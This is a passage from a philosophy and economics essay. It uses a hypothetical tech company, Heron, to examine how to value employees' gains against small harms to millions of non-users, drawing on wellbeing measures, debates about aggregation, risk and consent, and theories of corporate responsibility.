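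That document, HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021), values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices and is still the current version. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the government would update it, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 guidance and said the new Green Book had reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

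Suppose Heron's employees rate their life satisfaction 0.05 points higher, on average, than they would in their next-best jobs. That is a gain of 2,500 WELLBYs a year for the whole staff. If Heron's products lowered the life satisfaction of 2,500 teenagers from 7 to 6 for a year, the loss would cancel the staff's gain.

This scale is especially useful for measuring effects on children, who have little money to pay with. It also lets analysts compare an illness with a pleasant job without putting a price on either.

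Robbins's problem remains because two people who feel the same may give different scores, such as 7 and 8. Averaging helps if both groups have the same mix of generous and harsh raters, but not if teenagers tend to use the scale differently from engineers. Following the same people over time is more reliable than comparing groups at one moment, as long as people don't change how they use the scale.

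Small effects are also hard to measure. If Heron lowers the life satisfaction of 300 million non-users by 0.001 points each, the loss is 300,000 WELLBYs, or 120 times the staff's gain. But people's ratings typically differ by a couple of points, so a survey would have to cover more than 100 million people to detect such a small change reliably. Life satisfaction is therefore a poor scale for a slight annoyance to a whole country, though it works well for a serious harm to a known group.

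Viscusi adds that measures of wellbeing and money can give opposite results. People report the least happiness in middle age, which is also when they place the highest value on avoiding a risk of death. He regards this as a reason to trust what people will pay, but it may only show that the two scales measure different things. For example, a tired 45-year-old with three children can be less happy than her retired mother and still have more reason to stay alive.

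Income-weighted money is the best main scale for a company like Heron, because most of the evidence is in dollars and the aim is to measure welfare. An analyst should also show the unweighted total, so that readers who reject the weights can see how much they change the result. The analyst should use life satisfaction to check the value placed on serious harms such as depression.

### The full sum for Heron

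So far, the comparison includes only Heron's employees and non-users. Suppose Heron's owners gain $3 billion a year, each non-user loses $20, and Heron has 200 million users. Each user's individual consumer surplus is $50, but her product market surplus is −$10, because she would be better off if nobody had the products. The table gives the totals in plain money, in billions of dollars a year.

| | With individual consumer surplus | With product market surplus |
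|---|---|---|
| 50,000 staff, +$39,000 each | +1.95 | +1.95 |
| Owners | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| 300 million non-users, −$20 each | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| 200 million users, +$50 or −$10 each | +10.00 | −2.00 |
| Total | +8.95 | −3.05 |
| Total without the staff | +7.00 | −5.00 |

Both totals add up small losses to millions of people, a step some philosophers reject. The totals differ by $12 billion, more than six times the staff's gain, entirely because the analyst measures users' gains differently in each.

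The −$3.05 billion is the right total for judging whether society is better off with Heron than with nothing in its place, because the +$50 is based on all the other users staying. Heron's defenders would prefer the +$8.95 billion, and they could cite real survey answers to support it.

Leaving the staff out of the sum doesn't change the sign of either result. Their $1.95 billion gain changes the sign only if everyone else has a combined net loss smaller than that. If the figures for owners and non-users stay the same, this happens when the average user gains between $5.25 and $15. Below $5.25, Heron does more harm than good even with the staff's gains included, and above $15 it does more good than harm even without them. OMB calls values at which the answer changes "switch points" and recommends looking for them when the evidence is uncertain.

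The staff's surplus could also be larger than 13% of pay. To bring the −$3.05 billion up to zero, it would have to reach a third of their pay, or $100,000 each. A few people with rare skills might gain that much, but 50,000 employees who could work for other technology companies are unlikely to.

Counting the staff's whole pay instead of their surplus would change Heron's net result from −$3.05 billion to +$10 billion, because its payroll is $15 billion. A press release that listed the payroll as a benefit would therefore reach the wrong conclusion, even if every other figure were correct.

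Income weights make the staff's gain matter even less. Suppose the owners earn $200,000 on average and users and non-users earn $60,000. With e at 1.4, and again ignoring taxes, the staff's gain counts as $0.2 billion and the owners' as about $0.56 billion. The totals fall to about +$4.8 billion and −$7.2 billion. The staff's gain now determines whether the total is positive or negative only if the average user gains between about $26.20 and $27.20.

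Weighting changes neither sign in this example, but it can reverse a closer result. If the average user gained $20, Heron's total would be +$2.95 billion unweighted and about −$1.2 billion weighted. Most of the gains that the weights shrink go to the owners, who are fairly rich, while the losses fall on people with ordinary incomes.

These totals look more precise than they are. OMB warns that an estimate usually can't be more precise than its most uncertain component, which for Heron is probably the value of its products to users. An error of $9.75 in the average user's gain would change the total by as much as the staff's entire surplus. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on finding out whether users would prefer a world without Heron, and very little on refining the 13%.

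## Whether many small harms can outweigh large gains to a few

The totals for Heron depend on multiplying a small loss by 300 million people. If losses to different people can't be added together, a negative total is no reason to think Heron makes society worse off.

Suppose that non-users together lose exactly what Heron's employees gain, which the previous section put at $39,000 a year for each of 50,000 people, or $1.95 billion in total. That loss could be spread across 300 million people who each lose $6.50 from a few extra scam calls. It could also fall on 30,000 people who each develop a serious illness they would have paid $65,000 to avoid.

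Philosophers hold three main views about such cases. Under full aggregation, enough small losses can outweigh any large one. Under no aggregation, losses to different people never add up. Under limited aggregation, smaller claims add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

### The case for adding everything up

Cost-benefit analysis relies on full aggregation. The main argument for aggregating fully is that a $6.50 loss is as bad for the 300-millionth person as for the first. If total harm stopped growing, later victims would count for less only because so many others were suffering too. Steuwer raises this objection in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* to views on which total harm approaches a ceiling. Near the ceiling, preventing one more severe disability would be worth almost nothing, so curing one person's headache could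 be worth more.

Another argument assumes that it is always worse for three people to each lose half an amount than for one person to lose all of it. Replacing each loss with three losses half as large, 13 times in a row, turns one person's $65,000 loss into a loss of about $8 for each of 1.6 million people. If every step makes things worse, the final outcome is worse than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to identify a step that did not make things worse, or deny that a series of changes for the worse must lead to a worse outcome.

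Full aggregation can treat a $65,000 loss as more than 10,000 times as bad as a $6.50 loss, because each further dollar matters more to someone who has already lost a lot. Under the formula for income weights with e at 1.4, losing $30,000 of a $60,000 income is as bad as about $48,000 of tiny losses spread over people with that income. This may largely explain why concentrated losses seem worse. To isolate the dispute about adding, suppose that Heron's figures already allow for such differences, so that equal sums represent equal amounts of welfare.

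The best-known case against full aggregation comes from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. After an accident in a television station's transmitter room, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks from the equipment. Rescuers can stop the shocks only by interrupting a World Cup match that billions of people are watching. If the viewers' small pleasures add up, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones there, and most people find that appalling. Some supporters of aggregation avoid this result by judging general rules, instead of single acts, by their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of them think the rules with the best consequences would require rescuing him.

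### Refusing to add across people

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects this kind of adding altogether. He imagines owning a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, he would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. Most people think he should save the five because five deaths are worse than one, but David might ask, "Worse for whom?", since no one would lose more than one life.

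He applies the same reasoning to smaller harms. Many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. He thinks it would be contemptible for a crowd to ask one person to accept a great pain on the grounds that the crowd's slight pains add up to more.

Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) replies to a related argument by Taurek, who thought that a man who can save either his own arm or a stranger's life may save his arm. Taurek inferred that a bystander facing the same choice has no duty to save the life either. The inference works only if the man and the bystander have the same duties, which is doubtful, since the man may favour the arm because it is his, while the bystander has nothing at stake.

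*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* develops one of Taurek's later ideas. Two people's sprinting abilities don't add up the way their weights do. If one person runs 100 metres in 20 seconds and another in 19, their abilities don't combine into one that can be compared with Usain Bolt's. The paper argues that the importance of what happens to people may be like sprinting ability or curiosity, which don't add up across people. The analogy shows that refusing to add harms together is coherent, but it doesn't settle whether harms do add up. As the paper admits, a thousand deaths seem far worse than one, so harm seems to add up in a way that sprinting ability does not.

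On Taurek's view, Heron is better for its engineers and worse for its non-users, and there is no further fact about whether it is better overall. The net effect could still be a correct sum of dollars, but it would have no moral significance. This view is hard to accept because it implies that a regulator who could prevent either one illness in Ohio or 30,000 in Texas would have no reason to choose Texas.

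Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, credits Michael Otsuka with suggesting that a policy of saving the larger number could be in everyone's interests beforehand, since each person is more likely to end up in the larger group. That may justify a government in choosing Texas if nobody knows in advance who will fall ill. The argument doesn't apply to Heron, because a cleaner in Ohio already knows that she isn't one of its engineers.

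### Limited aggregation

Most critics of full aggregation want to rescue Jones but also to save five lives instead of one. Scanlon's contractualism makes it hard to do both. It judges an act by whether people could reasonably reject a principle allowing it, and each person may object only on their own behalf, which is called the individualist restriction. This protects Jones, since no viewer's complaint about missing some football is as strong as his. But two drowning people cannot combine their complaints either, so it is unclear why a rescuer should save them instead of a third person.

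Scanlon answered that when one person's claim balances another's, a third person's claim should break the tie, because otherwise her presence would make no difference. Zhang (2024) points out in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that a lottery with better odds for the larger group would also take account of her. Breaking ties also doesn't explain why a claim to rescue seems stronger when a billion people are in danger than when two are.

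Many people think that saving enough people from paraplegia can justify letting one person die, but that curing headaches cannot, no matter how many. Scanlon therefore suggested that lesser harms count against a greater one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Frances Kamm had defended a similar idea. She thought that if we can either save one person's life or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat should not affect whom we save.

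These proposals remain unfinished. Scanlon later wrote that he had not believed he had solved the problem. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he said that his formulation of contractualism seems to have serious problems, though he still finds the idea of justifying our conduct to each person fruitful.

Defenders of limited aggregation mainly have to explain why some harms are irrelevant. The simplest explanation, as Lazar describes it in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, is that these harms are too small compared with the harms they compete against. He prefers a test from Alex Voorhoeve. If someone could either avoid her own headache or save a stranger's life, she would have a duty to save the life. She therefore can't complain when a third party saves the stranger instead of preventing her headache, and neither can anyone else with a headache. But she would not have to give up her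 legs to save the stranger, so claims to keep one's legs are relevant, and enough of them can outweigh a life.

Zhang objects that promises can distort this test. Suppose a woman has solemnly promised to save a friend's life even if it means losing both arms. She may have a duty to sacrifice them, but their loss still matters to everyone else.

Zhang's own explanation starts with a collector who could afford a $900 stamp if his rich uncle died. The stamp gives him no reason at all to hasten his uncle's death, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh, because treating it as a reason would show a failure to understand the value of a life. On this account, a headache likewise stops being a reason when a life is at stake, though it remains a reason to hand someone an aspirin.

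Zhang also tries to show that a theory based on individuals can allow adding across people. Each reason for accepting a rule must belong to an individual, but the rule itself may depend on how many people are affected. Suppose a rescuer saves Ann and lets Bob and Carl die. Bob can ask why the rescuer would let two people die to save Ann but would not let one die to save him, when his life matters as much as hers. This is Bob's own complaint, even though it refers to a number, and it gets stronger as his group gets larger. When the stakes are unequal, the principle is that what we would give up for each person should be proportional to what that person has at stake.

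This is a better justification than breaking ties, but Bob's complaint depends on the premise that two deaths are a greater loss than one, which Taurek denied. The argument can persuade someone who accepts that losses add up but doubts that the total should decide what we do. It is unlikely to persuade anyone who denies that losses add up.

### When the few gain and the many lose

At Heron, a few people receive large benefits and many bear small harms. This is the reverse of the transmitter room case, in which a large harm to one person competes with small benefits to many.

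If a claim is irrelevant whenever it is far smaller than a competing one, this reversal helps Heron. Each engineer would lose $39,000 if Heron did not exist, which is 6,000 times what each non-user would gain, so the non-users' claims would be irrelevant however many non-users there were. This test would favor Heron even if it employed a single engineer and cost society $1.95 billion to preserve her $39,000. That result is absurd, so relative size alone can't be the right test.

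Voorhoeve's test gives a more sensible answer. A non-user who could save either her own $6.50 or an engineer's $39,000 might be ungenerous to choose her own money. But we owe duties of rescue to people in trouble, and without Heron the engineer would still have a job worth $261,000 a year to her. The non-user has no duty to give way, so her claim is relevant and adds to everyone else's. Zhang's account leads to the same conclusion, since someone can take $6.50 seriously and still understand the value of a pay rise.

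The arguments for protecting Jones therefore apply only weakly to the engineers, because they depend on his desperate situation. They would apply more strongly to an employee who needed Heron's health insurance to stay alive. Under limited aggregation, no number of scam calls could outweigh her life. But her claim is a reason to keep her insured, which society could do without keeping the rest of Heron's business.

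Parfit (2003) argues in *Justifiability to each person* that the individualist restriction fails to account for fairness when people start from unequal levels of wellbeing, which is another reason not to protect large gains automatically. Comparing only the size of each person's gain or loss would favour an engineer over a poorer non-user, because the engineer has more to gain. Someone who wants to help the worst off would often favour the non-user.

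Read strictly, Zhang's principle of proportion favours the engineers when the totals are equal, because it gives extra weight to people with more at stake. With all 50,000 engineers, closing Heron for one non-user would sacrifice 300 million times the non-user's stake, while keeping it open for one engineer would sacrifice 50,000 times hers. If Heron employed only one engineer, keeping it open for her would still sacrifice $1.95 billion, or 50,000 times her stake. But closing it would then sacrifice only $39,000, or 6,000 times a non-user's stake, so the non-user could fairly complain.

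Some of a platform's other effects do resemble the transmitter room. A content moderator in Nairobi may develop a trauma disorder from work that lets billions of people see slightly fewer unpleasant posts. Under limited aggregation, the viewers' comfort would not outweigh her illness. But moderation also protects some users, such as a child whom a stranger is trying to blackmail, from serious harm, and that protection would count. An analyst therefore has to separate the serious benefits from the trivial ones, which a single figure for users' surplus doesn't do.

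### Harms too small to notice

Heron's defenders might argue that a loss nobody notices can't matter. Derek Parfit answered this kind of argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case he called the harmless torturers.

A thousand torturers each have one victim connected to a machine. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but is in agony by the end of the day. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims end the day in the same agony, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

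The torturers plainly still act wrongly. One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If a thousand turns together cause agony, at least some of them must have made the pain worse. On average, each turn causes a thousandth of the agony, so a torturer who affects a thousand victims does as much harm as he did before. This explanation adds up harm to different people, but Parfit also offered one that doesn't. On that explanation, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

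Parfit's case shows that a harm can count even if nobody notices it. But each victim in the case ends up in agony, and Heron's non-users do not, so it doesn't show that 300 million slight losses amount to something terrible.

The case does become relevant if many companies behave like Heron. If a thousand companies each cost a non-user $6.50 a year, she loses $6,500 a year. Nobody in this debate objects to adding up losses within one person's life. Scanlon's theory also judges principles, which apply to everyone in the same position, rather than one company's conduct alone. She could therefore object to a principle that lets every technology company impose a small loss on her, even if her complaint against Heron alone would be trivial.

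### The same loss as a risk

So far, the 30,000 people who fall ill could have been identified in advance. Suppose instead that Heron exposes each of 300 million non-users to an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of the illness. Each person's expected loss is $65,000 ÷ 10,000, or $6.50. But between 29,500 and 30,500 people will almost certainly fall ill, each losing $65,000.

The risk in this case is like 300 million losses of $6.50 on an ex ante view, which is based on each person's prospects beforehand, but like 30,000 losses of $65,000 on an ex post view, which is based on what happens to the people who are eventually harmed.

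Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, states the exact difference between the ex ante and ex post versions of limited aggregation. If someone's welfare is x under one option and would be y under the alternative, the harm to them from the first option is max{y − x, 0}. The ex ante version first calculates each person's expected welfare, then works out the expected harms, drops the irrelevant ones and adds up the rest. For each possible outcome, the ex post version works out the harms, drops the irrelevant ones and adds up the rest. It then averages the totals.

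The table compares the staff's gain with an equal loss under each view, assuming that a $39,000 gain and a $65,000 illness are close enough in size to be relevant to each other.

| View | $6.50 for each of 300 million | $65,000 for each of 30,000 known people | A 1-in-10,000 risk for each of 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| No aggregation | No overall verdict | No overall verdict | No overall verdict |
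| Limited, relevance by size, ex ante | Staff's gain wins | Tie | Staff's gain wins |
| Limited, relevance by size, ex post | Staff's gain wins | Tie | Tie |
| Limited, Voorhoeve's test | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Where the table shows a tie, any further loss to non-users would make Heron harmful on balance. The choice between judging the risk ex ante and ex post changes the result only if relevance depends on size. On other tests, that choice would matter if something more serious than a pay rise were at stake.

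### Choosing between ex ante and ex post

Francis uses this case against the ex ante view. We can save either Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die, or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, so an ex ante supporter of limited aggregation may treat their claims as irrelevant and save Ted. Letting 800 people die to save one is very hard to accept, and not yet knowing who they are does little to justify it.

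The philosopher Johann Frick, who favours the ex ante approach, accepts that it covers only part of morality. He thinks we also have reasons to promote people's wellbeing, and that these reasons can favour the 800. Francis replies that if those reasons give the right answers about risk without letting headaches outweigh deaths, they already achieve what the ex ante view was meant to achieve.

But vaccines are a problem for the ex post view. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious disease that doesn't kill, but gives each child a one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 100 children will die, but beforehand vaccination is in every child's interests, and most parents would want it. An ex post view that gives those deaths priority over the disease would rule out the programme.

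Heron's users are in a similar position to the children if they benefit from the product that puts them at risk. Suppose Heron gives each of its 200 million users $50 of value they wouldn't otherwise have, and each faces the same 1-in-10,000 risk. On average, each is $43.50 better off, although about 20,000 will fall ill. An adult who understands the risk could reasonably accept it. A non-user can't justify the risk to herself this way, because she gets nothing for it. The ex ante view is therefore much more persuasive for informed users than for non-users, or for children who can't judge the risk.

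Another kind of risk threatens everyone at once. Francis compares saving 100 Texans from certain death with saving eight million New Yorkers from a 1-in-10,000 chance of all dying together. Saving the New Yorkers prevents 800 deaths on average. But the usual ex ante views and many ex post views favour the Texans, because each New Yorker's risk is small and probably nobody in New York will die. Francis argues that this is a mistake. Each New Yorker's claim should count for less because the probability is low, but it should still be relevant because the possible harm is death.

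This matters for technology companies because a failure in one widely used product can hurt everyone who relies on it. If Heron had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of making all 300 million non-users ill, an analyst who dropped the risk because it was small for each person would ignore the sort of disaster regulators most need to prevent.

### Small risks that companies repeat

Lazar describes a problem for anyone who thinks trivial benefits can never outweigh a death. It is permissible to drive to the shops for popcorn, even though driving carries a tiny risk of killing someone. If people make enough of these trips, one will kill somebody. Either the trips are wrong or trivial benefits can sometimes justify a death.

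Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, turns this problem into a formal argument. A poisoned man will have a headache and then die unless he gets an antidote. One antidote will certainly save him but leaves the headache. Another almost certainly cures both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

1. You may give one person the risky antidote, since the chance of failure is negligible.
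2. If you may give it to one person, you may give it to each person in any long series of people in the same position.
3. If the series is long enough, about one person in every billion will almost certainly die, and the others will avoid a headache.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is wrong to make that result almost certain.
5. It is therefore permissible to cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving one life.

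Dougherty doesn't say whether we should give up our tolerance of tiny risks or our refusal to trade a life for headaches. He expects Parfit would reject the second step, since Parfit thought we may usually ignore a tiny chance, but not when it affects very many people or recurs very often.

A large platform can't dismiss a risk as negligible because it is tiny for each user, even if a person who serves a friend raw fish can. If a feature had a one-in-a-billion chance each day of killing each of Meta's 3.58 billion daily users, it would kill about 1,300 people a year, so a company of that size has to expect deaths from such a risk.

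### Problems with choosing between groups

Kowalczyk presents a puzzle in which limited aggregation leads to a choice that is worse for everyone beforehand. A ship carries medicine for three islands but can reach only one in time. Without the medicine, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 people on island C will each lose a finger. Suppose that losing an arm is relevant to a death, and that losing a finger is relevant to losing an arm but not to a death. Limited aggregation then favours B over A, C over B, and A over C.

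Fog now hides the ship's position. It could be near A and also able to reach B, near B and also able to reach C, or near C and also able to reach A, each with a one-third chance. Going to the farther island means a stressful delay for the people there.

Limited aggregation favours the farther island whichever position the ship is in, so the captain can conclude, even before the fog lifts, that he should go there. But every islander has a one-third chance of rescue whether he chooses the nearer or the farther island, and going to the nearer one avoids the delay, so all 1,001,001 islanders would prefer that. A captain who accepts limited aggregation must therefore either give every islander worse prospects or reject the very plausible rule that he should choose an option if it is right whichever position the ship is in.

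Older puzzles of this kind relied on the assumption that people would accept a small risk of death in return for a very good chance of avoiding a minor harm. Kowalczyk's puzzle doesn't need that assumption, because each islander faces the same chances either way. Supporters of the ex ante version go to the nearer island, and supporters of the ex post version go to the farther one. The puzzle is therefore a serious problem for limited aggregation, but not a contradiction that forces anyone to abandon the view.

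The puzzle arises because limited aggregation ranks the islands in a circle. An analyst comparing Lark as it is, Lark without night notifications, and a rival could get the same result, with each option better than one of the others and worse than the other. In his thesis, van Gils (2019) concludes that any view based on relevance works only when at most two groups have competing claims. An analyst who accepts limited aggregation should therefore choose one alternative for comparison before deciding which losses are relevant.

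Limited aggregation can have problems even with only two groups if their members face different harms, as the people affected by a real company do. Patrick Tomlin imagines a choice between saving one person from a major harm and saving ten from a moderate harm, in which the ten barely win. He then adds one person facing a minor harm to the first group and a million facing the same minor harm to the second. On Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation, the million do not count because their claims compete with a major harm, but the person added to the first group does, because her claim competes only with moderate and minor harms. The smaller group now wins, although the larger group gained far more members.

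Steuwer avoids this by balancing individual claims against each other, starting with the strongest. One of the million balances the lone newcomer, so she can't change the result. Steuwer also lets anyone with a strong claim veto considerations that are irrelevant to it, if they would stop her from being saved. In Kamm's case, the person who would die can therefore veto the sore throat. Zhang reaches the same verdicts by a different method. He first excludes claims that could have no bearing on the strongest one, then lets the remaining claims offset each other, starting with the weakest.

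Joe Horton argues that such repairs only move the problem. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* illustrates the difficulty with four hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, ward B has five people who will each lose a limb, ward C has 100 people facing paraplegia, and ward D has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Hart assumes that four limbs equal one life and four fingers equal one case of paraplegia. Limited aggregation then favours B over A and D over C. If the hospital merges A with C and B with D, we might expect the merged ward of B and D to take priority.

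But lost fingers are irrelevant when a life is at stake, so A beats D, and 100 cases of paraplegia easily outweigh five lost limbs, so C beats B. These comparisons suggest that A and C together should beat B and D together, even though the patients are the same. Hart concludes that no version of limited aggregation can always respect the principle that two winners combined must beat two losers combined.

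Hart thinks supporters can accept this, because combining things often changes their value. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. In the hospital case, the presence of a dying patient changes whether somebody's finger is relevant. But Hart insists that if one side gains more people, with more serious claims, than the other side does, these additions must never make it lose. He therefore favours A and C, and argues that Steuwer's view breaks a version of this requirement.

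Hart's reply convincingly defends limited aggregation, but it makes the view harder to apply to a company with several products. A messaging app and a video feed could each do more good than harm when judged alone, but more harm than good when judged together, even if neither affects the other's users.

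## Whether employees' gains can justify harming outsiders

A company can have a positive net effect and still treat some people in a way it has no right to. Suppose Heron's 200 million users are each $50 a year better off than they would be if nobody had its products. With the gains to staff and owners, the benefits come to $14.95 billion. If 300 million non-users lose $20 each, or $6 billion, Heron's net effect is +$8.95 billion. A non-user can accept these figures and still object that she never agreed to lose $20 for other people's benefit.

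If Heron points to its well-paid staff as a justification, her reply has three premises:

1. The company harms people who have not consented.
2. Harming one person needs a stronger justification than failing to give another person an equal benefit.
3. What employees gain is an improvement on an alternative that was already good.

If all three are true, employees' gains may not justify the harm even when the gains are larger. How much larger they would have to be is unclear, because there is no agreed way to decide how much more harms should count than benefits. Heron's total benefits are about 2.5 times its harms, which is enough if harms count double but not if they count triple. The staff's gains of $1.95 billion are only about a third of the harm, so they would not justify it on their own even if harms and benefits counted equally.

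### Harm and pure benefit

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defended the second premise in a 1999 article about whether parents can wrong a child by creating it. She noted that a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life. The man can't consent, but the injury prevents something worse.

Shiffrin then imagined a rich man who shares his wealth with a neighbouring island by dropping gold from a plane, in pieces worth $5 million each. One piece breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he still has a serious complaint. The gold is a pure benefit, meaning it improves his life without removing or preventing a harm. On her view, we may sometimes injure people without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but not to give them a pure benefit.

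Heron's position is worse than the rich man's, because the islander with the broken arm at least got the gold, while the outsiders Heron harms are not the employees who get the money.

The example is not decisive, because dropping gold on an inhabited island could easily kill someone, and readers may be reacting to the recklessness. But the premise is plausible without the example. Suppose a woman would need $20,000 to accept a broken arm. Breaking her arm and refusing an engineer a $20,000 raise both leave somebody $20,000 worse off than they could have been, but only breaking her arm seems to need a special excuse. People who judge acts purely by their results would deny any difference.

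Shiffrin was mainly concerned with conditions such as pain, injury and illness. Her argument therefore applies well to a teenager who becomes depressed, but much less to someone who gets a few extra scam calls.

The third premise is true of most of Heron's engineers. They would have well-paid jobs without Heron, so their surplus is a pure benefit. The premise is less likely to be true of a content moderator in Nairobi whose wages feed her children, or of 2,000 people in Barcelona who lose their jobs on the same day, because keeping them in work may prevent serious harm.

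A company can also usually stop a harm without eliminating jobs. Giving up the night notifications would cost Lark's employees $5 million, so Lark has to justify only that gain to its staff.

### Why a larger total does not repay the loser

A person who has a tooth drilled accepts pain now to avoid more pain later, which makes sense because she gets both the pain and the relief. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, wrongly extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that sacrificing one person for the rest simply uses that person for the benefit of others, because society is not a person who feels both the pain and the relief. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

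Rawls and Nozick drew different conclusions from it. Rawls thought economic inequalities were just only if they helped the worst-off group as much as possible. A follower of his would ask whether laws that allow companies like Heron do this, for instance because taxes on its engineers pay for poor children's schools. Nozick thought people had rights that no total of benefits to others could override, and he opposed taxing the rich to help the poor. A follower of his would ask whether Heron had violated anyone's rights. Heron would violate a non-user's rights by poisoning her water, but not by taking customers from her employer.

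Someone who adds up gains and losses can hold that each life matters separately and equally, and that this is why two people's losses matter more than one's, without believing that society is one large person. The separateness of persons therefore does not refute adding up gains and losses. It does explain why a total of +$8.95 billion is a poor answer to the non-user, since none of that money makes up for her $20 loss.

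### Who has consented

An adult who knows that a video feed may keep her awake can decide that watching it is worth the lost sleep. Her consent covers the harm to her, but not the harm to the flatmate whom her phone also wakes. Non-users usually haven't consented to the harm, so the first premise is strongest for them.

Not every user has consented either, since a fourteen-year-old can't judge the risk and an adult can't agree to a risk the company has hidden.

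Consent is also limited when users are in a product market trap. The student who would pay to make Instagram disappear agreed to use the app given that her friends use it, but she never agreed to that situation. Her consent is a good answer to the complaint that Instagram forced her to join, but not to the complaint that it has left her and her friends worse off.

### The risks of ordinary life

A common objection to a rule against harming anyone without consent is that everyone puts strangers at risk without asking them, so the rule would forbid driving to work. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, the philosophers Barry and Cullity calculate that fifty years of driving in the United States can be expected to shorten the lives of pedestrians under 20 by a total of 80 hours.

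We can defend driving because the risk from each driver is small and most people who bear it also benefit from cars, even if only through food deliveries. Neither defence works well for Heron. A 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of serious illness to each non-user would mean three victims for every five employees. That is a far greater risk per employee than an ordinary driver imposes, and the non-users get nothing in return.

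The economist Ronald Coase made a different objection in 1960, using the example of a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so Coase thought the problem was how to avoid the more serious harm.

Suppose quiet is worth $10,000 a year to the doctor and the machinery is worth $15,000 to the confectioner. If they can bargain easily, the machinery will run no matter which of them the law favours. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner will pay him somewhere between $10,000 and $15,000 to give it up. If he has no such right, he gets nothing, because the $10,000 he could offer isn't enough to stop the noise.

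Coase was right that preventing a harm has a cost, and the net effect already includes that cost. The total is the same whether or not the doctor has the right, but he is at least $10,000 better off when he has it. Knowing which outcome has the higher total therefore doesn't settle who should have to pay whom. Heron's non-users are in an even weaker position than the doctor, because 300 million people can't negotiate with a company over $20 each.

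### What compensation would change

Paying the non-users would answer much of their complaint. Giving each of them $20, plus $2 to process each payment, would cost Heron $6.6 billion a year. Staff and owners gain only $4.95 billion, so even if they gave up all of that, users would have to contribute about $8.25 each. Everyone could still be better off or no worse off.

Compensating someone after harming her is still different from getting her consent. Nozick pointed out that if she is paid exactly what she lost, the person who harmed her keeps the whole gain. If Heron had needed her agreement first, she could have held out for a share of the profit. Nozick also thought that people would live in fear if anyone could injure them and pay afterwards.

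In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine a man who drops a brick on a woman's foot and then pays her hospital bills. He has still wronged her, although refusing to pay might be a further wrong. A company that causes a teenager's depression and then pays for the treatment is in much the same position.

The money must also reach the person harmed. Meta's settlement money goes to the states, so a girl who became ill receives compensation only if her state spends some of it on her.

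### Whether a company may favour its own staff

Managers often say that their first duty is to their own people. Whether they are right depends partly on what a company is for.

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers work for the owners and should make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, managers may be generous to staff if this helps to recruit and keep good people, but if they are generous at the owners' expense without the owners' agreement, they are giving away someone else's money.

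R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) popularised stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should balance the interests of everyone who can affect the company or is affected by it. Rauterberg (2016) calls this the leading view in business ethics. Under the theory, employees have a claim of their own, but so do customers, suppliers and the wider public.

The philosopher Joseph Heath criticises both views. His market-failures approach holds that companies are allowed to seek profit because competitive markets can reach a point where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Markets fall short of this when, for example, companies ignore externalities or buyers don't know what they are buying. Managers may therefore pursue profit, but not by exploiting such failures. *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* derives rules from this, including minimising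 harmful externalities and not opposing regulation that would correct a market's defects.

Suppose that Lark's night notifications are legal. The three views then give different advice.

| View | May Lark be generous to staff? | May it keep the notifications? |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Yes, if it benefits the owners | Yes, unless they involve deception or breach ethical custom |
| Freeman | Yes, if it is fair to the other groups | It depends on how managers balance teenagers against staff and owners |
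| Heath | Yes, within the same limits as any other business decision | No, if the profit depends on harm that the price leaves out |

Freeman's view fits the idea that everyone's interests matter, but it lacks a method for balancing them. A manager who kept the notifications for the sake of 100 engineers and one who dropped them for the sake of the teenagers could both say they had considered every stakeholder. In *Business Ethics Without Stakeholders* (2006), Heath questions whether obligations to competing groups are a useful way to think about business ethics.

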